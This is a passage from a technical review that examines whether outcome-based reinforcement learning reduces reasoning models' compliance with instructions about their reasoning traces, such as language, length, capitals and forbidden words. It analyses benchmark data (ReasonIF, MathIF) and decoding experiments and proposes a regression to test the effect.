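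|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 16.0 | 26 | 0.035 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen, Thai | 9.4 | 37 | 0.032 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| OLMo 2, Chinese | 7.1 | 45 | 0.030 | 75.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama, Korean | 7.6 | 33 | 0.023 | 90.5 → 82.4 |
| Llama, Chinese | 8.8 | 18 | 0.015 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.2 | 35 | 0.004 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 0.7 | 39 | 0.003 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

Neither factor is enough alone. Qwen had a larger accuracy gap in Ukrainian than Llama did, but it almost never used English words and did not collapse. Multiplying the two factors gives an estimated pull that separates all fifteen combinations. Every combination with a pull of at least 0.030 collapsed, and none at 0.023 or below did.

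This gives the explanation some support, because success gaps and starting rates should matter if it is right. But the pattern was found after the fact in fifteen cases, five of them from OLMo 2, a mainly English model that collapsed in every language. The estimates are also crude. The formula requires the share of whole solutions in English, but English words at the start may be stray technical terms in a Korean solution. Accuracy on English problems is only a stand-in for the accuracy of English reasoning about Korean problems.

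Another result that doesn't fit is that the share of Korean words fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems to Qwen's Korean training. They suggest that harder problems widen the gap between the languages. Before training, however, the gap was smaller on the contest problems of MATH500 (28 points) than on GSM8K (35 points), and the estimated pull on MATH500 was only about 0.007. Either the estimate misses something about difficult problems, or a small pull can accumulate into a collapse under the right conditions.

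Qwen also used less Korean outside mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, Korean made up 23% of the words in its outputs after the harder training, compared with 72% after training on GSM8K alone and 75% after training on GSM8K with the language bonus.

A model may lose a rewarded property of its reasoning if later training stops rewarding it. R1 was trained with a language reward, and the researchers took a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating R1 and trained it on Korean problems with GRPO. Its share of Korean words dropped steeply. However, DeepSeek had optimised R1 only for Chinese and English, so the Qwen model may never have learned a strong habit of reasoning in Korean from R1's traces.

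### Smaller and stricter language rewards

Mistral, a French AI company, wanted its reasoning model to think in the user's language. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then ran a language classifier on each. If all three were in the same language, the output earned an extra 0.1 of reward. Mistral reports that this, together with translating some of the training problems, was enough for the model to follow the user's language closely while keeping its performance on reasoning tasks.

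A bonus of 0.1 can outweigh a gap in success rate of at most 10 points, so it would probably not have kept Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. Mistral's model may have reasoned almost equally well in the languages it trained on, in which case a small bonus would be enough and would barely reduce accuracy. The size of the gap between languages would also explain why accuracy fell sharply for Ukrainian but only slightly for R1, whose reward mainly concerned its two strongest languages.

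Mistral translated the problems into only a few languages, but the model could reason in others too. Control over a rewarded property, here the language of the reasoning, can apparently extend to new values. The model is still following a default, because it matches the language of the user's question without being instructed to.

What training preserves also depends on what the checker can detect. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a penalty of −1 unless a language detector finds only the question's language in both the trace and the answer. The method also rewards reasoning that agrees with an English version of the solution. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a model trained this way and found that its traces, supposedly in the target language, often contained Chinese and English words. The traces passed because the detector classified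 the text as a whole, and enough of it was in the right language. Kwon and colleagues also used an automatic language detector, so R1's 100% may include traces that weren't entirely in the requested language.

### Rewarding a requested length

Length offers a better test, because here the rewarded behaviour was following an instruction. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence such as "Think for 1,200 tokens" to each mathematics problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview with GRPO on the reward

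r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 costs as much as a wrong answer. No fixed habit can score well on this reward, because the same problem may come with a request for 300 tokens or 3,000. The model has to use the number in the prompt. (The length counted is that of the whole output, so it isn't purely a trace instruction, but the trace makes up most of a long output.)

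After 700 training steps, the average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the request. This average understates the error, because outputs that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 180 tokens for a request of 1,000. A further 500 steps reduced it to 10%. This shows that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters can learn to follow a numerical instruction about its reasoning, though far from perfectly, when the reward depends on doing so.

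This model, L1-Exact, was only about 1% less accurate than a version of DeepScaler that Aggarwal and Welleck trained under the same 4,000-token limit but without length requests. They then trained L1-Exact for 120 more steps, giving correct answers a larger reward the further the output fell below the requested length. The resulting model, L1-Max, was as accurate as the version trained without length requests.

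The model also followed length requests in other subjects, though less precisely. Its average error was 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general-knowledge questions. More training on mathematics cut these errors to 11% and 24%, so the model was learning something about length requests that wasn't specific to mathematics.

At least one larger developer has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps with the first reward and 100 with the second, on prompts that ask the model to think for at most some number of tokens between 1,024 and 16,384. When a model is trained this way, its reward depends on whether it follows length instructions, so its compliance with them shouldn't count as evidence about outcome-only training.

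L1 shows that rewarding a model for following length requests makes it follow them. Like any run that rewards compliance, it doesn't show why the model didn't already comply, because Aggarwal and Welleck didn't measure whether an earlier version had followed length requests.

### Did control spread to other instructions?

The main evidence comes from MathIF, where Fu and colleagues tested three models, each trained from the one before: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview and L1.

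| Model | All instructions followed (%) | Correct without instructions (%) | Correct with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview | 14.5 | 58.1 | 36.2 |
| L1-Exact | 19.8 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| L1-Max | 19.8 | 55.5 | 45.7 |

Compliance falls from 72 of 420 prompts to 61 after ordinary reinforcement learning, then rises to 83 after training with the length reward. This is what one would expect if rewarding a model for following one instruction made it more obedient in general. The drop is about one standard error and the rise about two, so the rise is probably real and the drop may not be. L1-Max has the same score as L1-Exact, but it was made from L1-Exact, so it hardly counts as a second confirmation.

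A simpler explanation for the rise is that L1 also learned to write shorter outputs, which could account for nearly all of its improvement. Fu and colleagues trained the same distilled model with different length limits, and the version limited to 1,000 tokens complied on 80 prompts, only three fewer than L1, even though that version's reward had nothing to do with instructions. The second formula allows this kind of spread, in which compliance with an unrewarded instruction rises because it tends to go with the rewarded property.

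L1's training may also have helped directly with MathIF's word limits. A breakdown by type of instruction would show whether L1 also improved at following others, such as those about capital letters and bullet points. Even then, the result would probably apply to answers rather than traces.

The correctness columns show a clearer difference. Adding instructions lowered accuracy by 21 or 22 points for the first two models, but by only 10 or 11 for the L1 models. Perhaps L1 had learned to handle an extra request while still solving the problem. Or perhaps the other two models reasoned about the instructions until they ran out of tokens, which L1's shorter outputs would avoid.

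R1's intermediate versions provide another hint. During its first round of reinforcement learning, which included the language reward, accuracy on AIME rose from 59% to 74%, while the IFEval score barely moved, from 71.7% to 72.0%. Rewarding one property of the trace evidently didn't make the answers follow instructions better. It may have offset a decline, but only a matching run without the language reward could show that. In the MathIF experiments, the small reward for reasoning markers also made no reliable difference to how well models followed other instructions.

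Control has so far carried over to other languages and subjects, but nobody has shown that it carries over from one kind of trace instruction to another. Aggarwal and Welleck already have the models to test this fairly. Their comparison version of DeepScaler had the same starting point and 4,000-token limit as L1, but no length requests. If, among traces of similar length, L1 followed *ReasonIF*'s instructions about JSON, capitals and commas better than the comparison model did, the length reward would have taught it something about following instructions in its reasoning.

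## Whether compliance is lowest where it costs accuracy

If training on outcomes reduces compliance because complying leads to fewer correct answers, compliance should fall sharply for an instruction like a tight word limit and hardly at all for one like a ban on commas. No one has published a direct test of this, but two benchmarks and a few measurements of accuracy provide indirect evidence.

### Six kinds of instruction

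*ReasonIF* takes its 300 questions from five sources: school arithmetic (GSM8K), two American mathematics contests (AMC and the harder AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school science (ARC). Kwon and colleagues randomly assigned each question one of six types of instruction. The model has to reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, wrap its reasoning in JSON, write in capitals or avoid commas. Each type has 43 to 56 prompts.

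They ran six open models from 2025 on these prompts, then again with the models reasoning in the answer and the instruction applying there. Qwen3-235B complied most often, 25.0% of the time in its traces and 78.7% in its answers, compared with averages of 15.6% and 57.3%.

Part of the 15.6% is accidental compliance. Fourteen of the 52 language prompts ask for English, which most models would use anyway. The word limits are based on GPT-OSS-120B's traces and set so that it would stay within them about one time in five without any instruction. A model that ignored every instruction and reasoned in English would therefore comply on about 8% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-OSS-20B. The 8% would be lower for a model that wrote longer traces than GPT-OSS-120B.

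Compliance varied widely by type of instruction. Every model followed more than 27% of the language instructions, and R1, whose training included a language reward, followed all 52. R1 rarely followed the other types. No model complied on more than 75 of the 300 prompts, so R1 complied on at most 23 of the 248 that weren't about language.

No model ever produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, though neither instruction seems to take anything away from the reasoning. The disclaimer should interfere even less, because it comes after the reasoning has finished and can hardly change the answer, yet GPT-OSS-20B never added it. If models stopped following instructions simply because following them reduced accuracy, they should have kept following these three.

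Instructions to reason in capitalised words or JSON may reduce accuracy more than they seem to. Tokenizers tend to break capitalised words into more and rarer tokens, and JSON needs brackets and escaped quotation marks throughout. GPT-OSS-120B can write its reasoning in JSON, and did so 75% of the time when the reasoning was part of the answer. But Kwon and colleagues don't report accuracy by instruction type, so their scores can't show how much any of the six instructions reduces accuracy.

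The ranking could also reflect how strict each check is. A trace that is supposed to be in capitals fails if it contains a single lower-case letter, whereas the language detector classifies the text as a whole.

### What complying costs

The relation between compliance and accuracy has been measured reasonably well only for instructions about which language to reason in. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models on 370 mathematics and science questions, each in eleven languages. One version of the prompt told the model which language to reason in. A second version also began the model's reasoning trace with a sentence, written in the requested language, saying that it would think in that language. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, adding this sentence raised compliance on AIME problems from 46.3% to 97.9%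 and lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%.

We can use the two-option formula to estimate how much accuracy a model loses by complying. If accuracy is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀, then raising compliance from p to p′ lowers accuracy by (p′ − p)(a₀ − a₁). Here accuracy fell by 8.5 points as compliance rose by 51.6 points, so reasoning in the requested language lowered accuracy by about 16 points. The same calculation gives a loss of between 16 and 25 points on AIME for all five models with at least 7 billion parameters. This calculation assumes that the opening sentence lowers accuracy only by changing the language, which is probably close to true, but Qi and colleagues didn't test it.

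The type of instruction that models follow most often considerably reduces their accuracy. This counts against the prediction, at least in its simplest form.

Differences between languages are awkward too. When Qi and colleagues asked the same 32B model to think in Russian about AIME problems, it did so at least 80% of the time, whatever language the question was in. When they asked for French, it reasoned almost entirely in English, except on questions in Swahili, where it used French 30% of the time. It would be surprising if French cost this model so much more accuracy than Russian. (They saw the same failure with French in the full R1, which followed all eleven of the French instructions in *ReasonIF*. The two benchmarks word their prompts differently and use different problems, and either might explain the conflict.)

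For length, the closest measurement is of the most extreme limit, no reasoning at all. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to give only an answer. In the five models whose thinking mode they could switch off completely, a strict version of this instruction raised compliance on open-ended questions from almost nothing to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Dividing the fall in accuracy by the rise in compliance gives an estimated loss of nearly 40 points when a model complies. This estimate is probably too high, because the instruction may also have shortened the working in outputs that didn't comply.

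On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy held fairly steady, and the models also wrote less reasoning before answering. This is what we would expect if models comply least where complying lowers accuracy most. Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions in different formats and found that supplying candidate answers made bare answers much easier to produce, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain the pattern. However, they measured visible text in ordinary answers rather than reasoning traces. Models could also have learned the pattern long before any reward training, because human-written solutions show more working for open-ended problems.

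The table shows compliance and the accuracy lost by complying for each of the six instruction types in *ReasonIF*. GPT-OSS-20B's figure for word limits and commas is an upper bound. The model complied on about 33 prompts in total. At least 14 of those were about language and none were from the other three types, so at most about 19 were about word limits or commas.

| Instruction | Compliance in traces | Measured accuracy cost |
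|---|---|---|
| Named language | Over 27% for all six models, 100% for R1 | About 16 to 25 points on AIME, for models of 7B and above |
| Word limit | At most about 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, together with commas | None for these limits; possibly up to 40 points for giving no reasoning at all |
| No commas | At most about 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, together with word limits | None |
| Closing disclaimer | 0% for GPT-OSS-20B | None, but presumably close to zero |
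| JSON | 0% for all six models | None |
| Capitals | 0% for all six models | None |

The loss of accuracy has been measured for only two of the six instruction types, and the two measurements used different models and different questions, so no correlation between compliance and loss of accuracy can be computed.

Fine-tuning results give a rough estimate of how much complying lowers accuracy on average. When Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that followed instructions, compliance rose by 16 points and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance was 33 points above its starting level and accuracy had fallen to 68%. If complying caused the whole loss, it would lower accuracy by about 25 points in the first case (4/0.16) and 27 in the second (9/0.33). Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting and a mismatch between the training and test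 questions. If they are right, complying lowers accuracy by less than these estimates, perhaps much less.

### Harder problems

Models also tended to follow instructions about their reasoning less on sources where they were less accurate. Kwon and colleagues computed each model's accuracy and trace compliance on each of the five sources. The correlation between the two was positive for all six models and averaged 0.784.

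Hard problems produce long traces, which break rules more easily, so they also computed the correlation with trace length held constant.

| Model | Correlation | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 |

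Length accounts for much of the relationship in Qwen3-235B and R1 and for none of it in the GPT-OSS models. But each correlation rests on only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only those for GPT-OSS-20B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B do. Holding length constant raises the threshold to 0.95, which only GPT-OSS-20B exceeds. All six correlations are positive, which is stronger evidence, but the models share the same prompts, so a source that happened to receive many language instructions would show high compliance for every model.

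If training reduces compliance where complying lowers accuracy, that could explain why models comply less on harder problems. On school arithmetic, a model may succeed whether or not it complies, so training would not push compliance down. On contest problems, it may need all the tokens available, so complying could lower its accuracy. But this correlation compares different prompts, while the effect of training depends on how compliance and reward vary together across outputs for the same prompt. Models might instead comply less on hard problems simply because they have more to attend to.

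Outcome reward also can't be the direct cause in every model that shows the pattern. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has one of the two strongest correlations, and it was trained to reason purely by imitation. The distilled 32B model that Qi and colleagues tested, also trained by imitation, followed 94% of language instructions on school mathematics and 46% on AIME. Forcing compliance lowered its accuracy by about 16 points on AIME and had no measurable effect on school mathematics. Low compliance and a large accuracy loss therefore occur together in a model that has had no reinforcement learning of its own. The model may have inherited this pattern from R1's traces, or problem difficulty may cause both.

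Compliance similarly falls on harder problems in MathIF, whose checker probably reads only the answer. The 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested followed every instruction on an average of 39% of GSM8K prompts and 17% of AIME prompts, with the other three problem sets in between. The two Open-Reasoner-Zero models were exceptions, with low compliance on every problem set and slightly higher compliance on AIME than on GSM8K. An effect of outcome reward should be easy to see in these two models because they went through reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

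Fu and colleagues also found that adding the instructions lowered accuracy for 21 of the 23 models, by as much as 23 points. For the four models they broke down by problem set, the relative loss was larger on GSM8K, the easiest set, than on AIME, the hardest. If the loss of accuracy determined compliance, we would expect the larger loss on AIME, where compliance was lowest.

A larger relative loss of accuracy on GSM8K than on AIME is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that models comply least where complying lowers accuracy most. An instruction can lower accuracy through compliance only when the model complies, and models complied more than twice as often on GSM8K. The loss there would therefore be more than twice as large even if complying spoiled the same fraction of correct answers on both sets. If the relative loss on GSM8K were only slightly larger, that would imply that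 complying spoils a larger fraction of correct answers on AIME.

Some of the losses are also too big for full compliance to explain. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost 21 points of accuracy but followed all its instructions on only 17% of prompts. Even if complying had turned a correct answer into a wrong one every time, 4 points would remain unexplained. The same is true of DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The rest of the loss must come from outputs that broke at least one instruction. These models may have used up their tokens deliberating about the instructions, or lost accuracy by obeying one instruction out of three. A required format may also sometimes stop the checking program from recognising a correct answer. The drop in accuracy on MathIF therefore shouldn't be used to measure how much accuracy models lose by complying.

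### Outputs that are both correct and compliant

Fu and colleagues argue more directly for a trade-off between accuracy and compliance. They sorted the outputs of four models by whether the answer was correct and whether the model had followed every instruction. Outputs that met both criteria were rarer than those that were only correct, and also rarer than those that only followed every instruction. They conclude that models often achieve one at the expense of the other.

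This is suggestive, but two unrelated events also rarely coincide when each is uncommon. The table shows how often compliance and correctness would coincide if they were unrelated, based on each model's overall rates on MathIF.

| Model | Followed all (%) | Correct (%) | Expected both (%) | Expected correct only (%) | Expected followed only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 32.1 | 9.0 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
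| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 31.7 | 5.4 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6 | 51.9 | 7.0 | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 14.1 |

If correctness and compliance were independent, "both" would be the rarest of the three outcomes for three of the four models, and within half a point of the rarest for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Under independence, this happens whenever a model solves fewer than half the problems and follows its instructions on fewer than half the prompts, so the ranking gives almost no information about a trade-off.

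It would be more useful to compare the observed share of "both" with the expected share. Easy problems raise compliance and accuracy together, which should push the observed share above the expected one. If the observed share were lower anyway, something would have to be counteracting that effect, and a good candidate would be that complying reduces accuracy. The comparison still wouldn't measure the covariance in the training formula, because Fu and colleagues seem to have scored only one output per prompt.

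### Low compliance and falling compliance

Even perfect data on finished models would not fully test the prediction, which is that compliance falls fastest where it lowers accuracy, because a benchmark measures only where compliance ended up. Suppose that during reinforcement learning compliance with the capitals rule went from 1% to 0% and compliance with a word limit went from 60% to 20%. A benchmark of the finished model would rank capitals lowest, although compliance with the word limit fell forty times as much. The JSON and capitals rules, which score zero in *ReasonIF*, could easily have had near-zero compliance before training. If so, outcome reward had almost nothing to erode, and those zeros are not evidence for the prediction or, strictly, against it.

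*When Models Reason in Your Language* allows a rough before-and-after comparison, although Qi and colleagues don't present their results that way. Two of their six models are Skywork-OR1 7B and 32B, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025) made from the R1-distilled models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a reward of 1 or 0 from a rule-based checker, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is about as close to a pure outcome reward as released models get. Qi and colleagues also tested the starting models of the same sizes with the same prompts.

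The table shows compliance with the language instruction under the ordinary prompt. The cost column shows the result of the earlier calculation for the starting model. MGSM is a set of school math problems in several languages.

| Size and problem set | Estimated cost before RL (points) | Compliance before → after RL (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME | 22 | 48.5 → 27.6 | −0.90 |
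| 7B, GPQA | 14 | 44.4 → 23.7 | −0.94 |
| 7B, MGSM | 11 | 79.3 → 72.8 | −0.36 |
| 32B, AIME | 16 | 46.3 → 32.9 | −0.56 |
| 32B, GPQA | 13 | 42.3 → 32.8 | −0.41 |
| 32B, MGSM | none found | 94.0 → 83.1 | −1.16 |

Compliance fell in all six rows, by between 6 and 21 points. The instructions were about the reasoning traces themselves, the models followed them often enough for a drop to show, and most of the drops are far too large to be sampling noise. This is better evidence that outcome-only training lowers trace compliance than anything in MathIF, though it comes from one team's training recipe at two model sizes and covers one type of instruction.

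It is much less clear whether compliance fell more where complying reduced accuracy more. In the 7B model it roughly did, since compliance held up best on MGSM, where complying reduced accuracy least. In the 32B model, compliance fell most on MGSM in log-odds, and by more percentage points there than on GPQA, even though forcing compliance on MGSM didn't reduce accuracy. Lost accuracy can't explain this. A stronger habit of reasoning in English would easily explain it, and the model could have learned that habit on training problems that presumably didn't ask for any particular language.

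### A regression that would test the prediction

A proper test needs many instructions, several outputs per prompt and two checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run. At an early checkpoint, researchers would sample outputs for each instruction and compare the success of complying and non-complying traces on the same prompt. Averaged over prompts, with more weight on those where compliance varies more, this gives a cost c for each instruction. They would then measure compliance again at a later checkpoint and fit

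L_later − L_early = α + β·c + γ·L_early + error

with one data point per instruction. L is the log-odds of complying. The coefficient β is the prediction itself, and it should be negative. The intercept α absorbs whatever lowers compliance with all instructions alike, such as longer traces. The last term adjusts for starting compliance, which matters because loss of variety hits instructions that the model already tended to ignore.

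Early compliance appears on both sides of the equation, so an overestimate at the early checkpoint would look like a steep decline later. Calculating the change from one half of the early outputs and the adjustment from the other half avoids this.

*ReasonIF*'s six instruction types are too few to estimate three coefficients. JSON and capitals would have to be excluded anyway, because at 0% compliance the log-odds are undefined and there are no complying traces from which to estimate the accuracy loss. Around thirty instructions would be more reasonable, and many could be versions of one another, such as word limits at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of a model's usual length, which differ in their effect on accuracy but hardly at all in form. With 100 prompts per instruction and 16 outputs per prompt, the estimated accuracy loss for an instruction that the model follows half the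 time would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Thirty instructions would then require 48,000 outputs per checkpoint, which takes little compute compared with the training run.

Results for tight word limits would still be hard to interpret, because these limits lower accuracy and also conflict with a habit of long reasoning. The researchers could measure the habit separately by recording how often traces from both checkpoints satisfy each rule when the prompt doesn't mention it. If traces under 500 words also become rare on prompts that don't mention a limit, that change belongs in the regression as another variable.

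Some of the training prompts would also need to contain trace instructions, while the reward scored only the answer. Few of the training prompts for Olmo 3's published checkpoints are likely to have had such instructions, so the same regression there would mostly measure habits carried over from prompts without them. Running it on those checkpoints first would take little compute, but a β near zero would be hard to interpret. In a training run that included the instructions, a β near zero alongside a clearly negative α would mean that compliance was falling for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

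## Whether the ability is lost or only unexpressed

None of the six models in *ReasonIF* ever reasoned in capitals when told to. They may be unable to, or they may be able to but almost never start. All six wrote their reasoning in capitals at least sometimes when it was part of the answer, so the only uncertainty is whether they can do it between the reasoning markers. One way to test this is to slightly change a released model, or how it generates text, and see whether it then complies.

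### The first word of the trace

Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think open nearly every trace with "Okay". Van Deventer and colleagues measured how much this changes when the models are instructed to write the trace in capitals, in Spanish, in leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits, such as "a" with "4") or without a certain word.

| First word | Qwen, no instruction | Qwen, with instruction | Olmo, no instruction | Olmo, with instruction |
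|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | 99.89% | 99.40% | 99.52% | 98.48% |
| "Alright" | about 0.1% | 0.44% | about 0.5% | 1.29% |
| Anything else | under 0.01% | about 0.16% | under 0.01% | about 0.23% |

The instructions made other openings at least 16 times as likely in Qwen and 23 times as likely in Olmo, so they clearly affect both models' predictions. But those openings were so unlikely to begin with that even a twentyfold increase makes little practical difference.

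Van Deventer and colleagues also measured the probability that a model's first token obeys the instruction. They used four instructions for which a program can check this: writing in capitals, writing in leetspeak, putting a set word before every sentence, and numbering the sentences. Each instruction raised the average probability in both models, but it stayed below 0.25% in every case.

At 0.25% compliance, a group of 16 training outputs would contain a complying opening about 4% of the time (1 − 0.9975¹⁶), and a group of 64 about 15% of the time. An outcome reward can favour or discourage complying traces only when a group contains some, so it would barely change compliance with these instructions, even if complying lowers accuracy a lot. In the two-option formula, p(1 − p) would be about a hundredth of its value at 50% compliance.

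These probabilities come from finished models, so they don't show how common complying openings were when reinforcement learning began. If they were already this rare, the reward had almost none to select against on prompts with these instructions. It could still have strengthened the habit of writing "Okay" on plain prompts, as part of the general loss of variety during training. If complying openings were common at the start, the reward may have made them rare. The models are at least as likely to have picked up the habit through imitation as through the reward.

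Benchmark sampling settings may make complying openings even rarer than training does. For some of their experiments, Van Deventer and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a single complying token has a probability of 0.25% at the neutral temperature of 1, its probability at 0.6 is about one in 20,000. A model that scores zero at 0.6 may therefore still assign some probability to complying traces.

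GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, is less rigid in how it opens its traces. It begins 78% of them with "The question" when the prompt has no trace instruction, and 30% when it has one. Its average compliance across eight trace instructions was 50%, far above the other two models. Three models are too few to show that flexible openings cause compliance, but GLM-5.2 presumably also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so low compliance doesn't inevitably result from it.

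### Barring the usual opening

If the opening word keeps a model from following an instruction, blocking that word should raise compliance. Van Deventer and colleagues prevented Qwen and Olmo from choosing "Okay" or "Alright" as the first token, then let them continue as usual. Across eight instructions, with 30 questions for each and three outputs per question, the average compliance score rose from 0.078 to 0.254 for Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 for Olmo.

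They also tried adding a worked example to the prompt, made up of another question and a few sentences of reasoning that followed the instruction. With both changes, the averages reached 0.490 for Qwen and 0.374 for Olmo. The example alone gave about 0.26 and 0.06, so in both models the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

The table shows the score with the instruction alone, then with the usual openings barred, then with the example added as well.

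| Instruction | Qwen3-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Set word before each sentence | 0.03 → 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 → 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.04 → 0.42 |
| Set word after each sentence | 0.06 → 0.20 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.05 → 0.24 |
| Capitals | 0.03 → 0.10 → 0.78 | 0.05 → 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Leetspeak | 0.01 → 0.26 → 0.65 | 0.02 → 0.05 → 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.03 → 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.78 → 0.44 |
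| Avoid a certain word | 0.32 → 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.06 → 0.02 → 0.16 |
| No first person | 0.14 → 0.47 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.13 → 0.14 |

Most of these scores measure how much of a trace complies, for example the share of its letters that are capitals, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of traces complied throughout. For the two prohibitions, a trace scores 0 if it breaks the rule even once and 1 otherwise.

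Barring two English words raised Olmo's score for reasoning in Spanish from 0.06 to 0.78. This change gives the model no information about how to follow the instruction, so Olmo must already have been able to write its traces in Spanish. That makes the result unusually good evidence that the ability was unexpressed rather than lost. The evidence is much weaker for numbered sentences, where Qwen still scored almost nothing.

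In one experiment, Van Deventer and colleagues began the model's reasoning trace with 1 to 64 tokens copied from an example that followed the instruction, then scored only what the model added. One token raised Qwen's score from 0.00 to 0.79 for numbering and from 0.04 to 0.88 for Spanish. For capitals, one token raised the score to only 0.19, but 64 tokens raised it to 0.98.

Some of the gain probably comes from a language model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it finds, so text in capitals leads to more capitals whether or not anyone asked for them. To test whether this explained the whole gain, the researchers also supplied the same openings without the instruction. Scores were higher with the instruction, so the models weren't only continuing a pattern.

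Supplying an opening can also lower compliance. GLM-5.2 scored 0.77 on numbered sentences without help, 0.05 with one supplied token and 0.51 with 64. A forced opening can evidently disrupt a model's own way of complying, so failing to recover compliance with this method is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Forbidden words respond differently

Supplying an opening did little to help the models follow the instruction to avoid a certain word. Qwen's score went from 0.25 to 0.23 with one supplied token and 0.32 with 64, while Olmo's stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. This is unsurprising, because opening with "Okay" doesn't break a ban on a different word, and the forbidden word can appear anywhere in the trace.

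Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that prohibitions depend on a different mechanism from instructions to add something or change the style. Their scoring may explain part of the difference. If a model avoids the first person in 98% of its sentences, a 50-sentence trace has only a 36% chance of scoring 1, whereas a score based on the share of complying sentences would be 0.98. An opening that helps for a while can therefore raise the score for capitals a great deal but barely change the score for a prohibition.

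How the reasoning opens can still affect whether a model follows a prohibition. Barring "Okay" as the opening raised Qwen's score for avoiding the first person from 0.14 to 0.47, possibly because "Okay" often leads into a sentence about what "I" should do.

Some models may fail a prohibition by restating it, as when a model begins by noting that it mustn't write "overlap". Nishimura-Gasparian tested many open models and found that the Qwen3.5 and Kimi families discussed their instructions in the trace very often. In Van Deventer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2-Thinking both scored 0.00 on avoiding a certain word. If they failed because they restated the rule, their scores are poor evidence about whether they could reason without the word. Checking whether the forbidden word first occurs in a sentence about the instruction would test this.

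### Using the barred opening to measure cost

Van Deventer and colleagues scored compliance regardless of whether the final answer was right. Their results therefore show that models can produce compliant traces more often, but not that they can reason equally well in them.

Measuring accuracy in the same experiment would help estimate how much complying lowers it. Benchmarks like *ReasonIF* can't show this when a model never complies, for example when it never reasons in capitals, because there are no complying traces to score. Barring the usual openings, such as "Okay", and adding an example would produce some. Researchers could sample several outputs per question with these changes and compare the accuracy of complying and non-complying traces. They would also need to bar the openings on prompts without an instruction, in case doing so lowers accuracy by itself.

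If reasoning traces in capitals were as accurate as ordinary ones, lost accuracy couldn't explain why the models avoid them. Much lower accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't practiced reasoning in capitals might do badly at first and improve with training.

### A few hundred training examples

Fine-tuning on traces that follow the instructions is a larger intervention than changing one word, and it could teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples, which raised its trace compliance from 11% to 27%. The examples covered the same six types of instruction as the test, with roughly 40 of each type. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for capitals, 14% for the closing disclaimer and 9% for JSON.

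The model can already write in capitals elsewhere, and forty examples seem too few to teach it to reason in capitals from scratch. They could be enough to teach it that instructions about capitals also apply to the reasoning trace. The smaller gain for JSON is harder to explain this way, since wrapping reasoning in JSON mostly means opening and closing a block correctly.

Compliance with word limits fell at first, then rose to 38%, above its starting level, after Kwon and colleagues trained on another 715 examples. Only 72% of their edited word-limit traces met the limit, compared with at least 93% for every other instruction type, so the training data were less reliable for this instruction. The longer training raised overall compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy by nine points.

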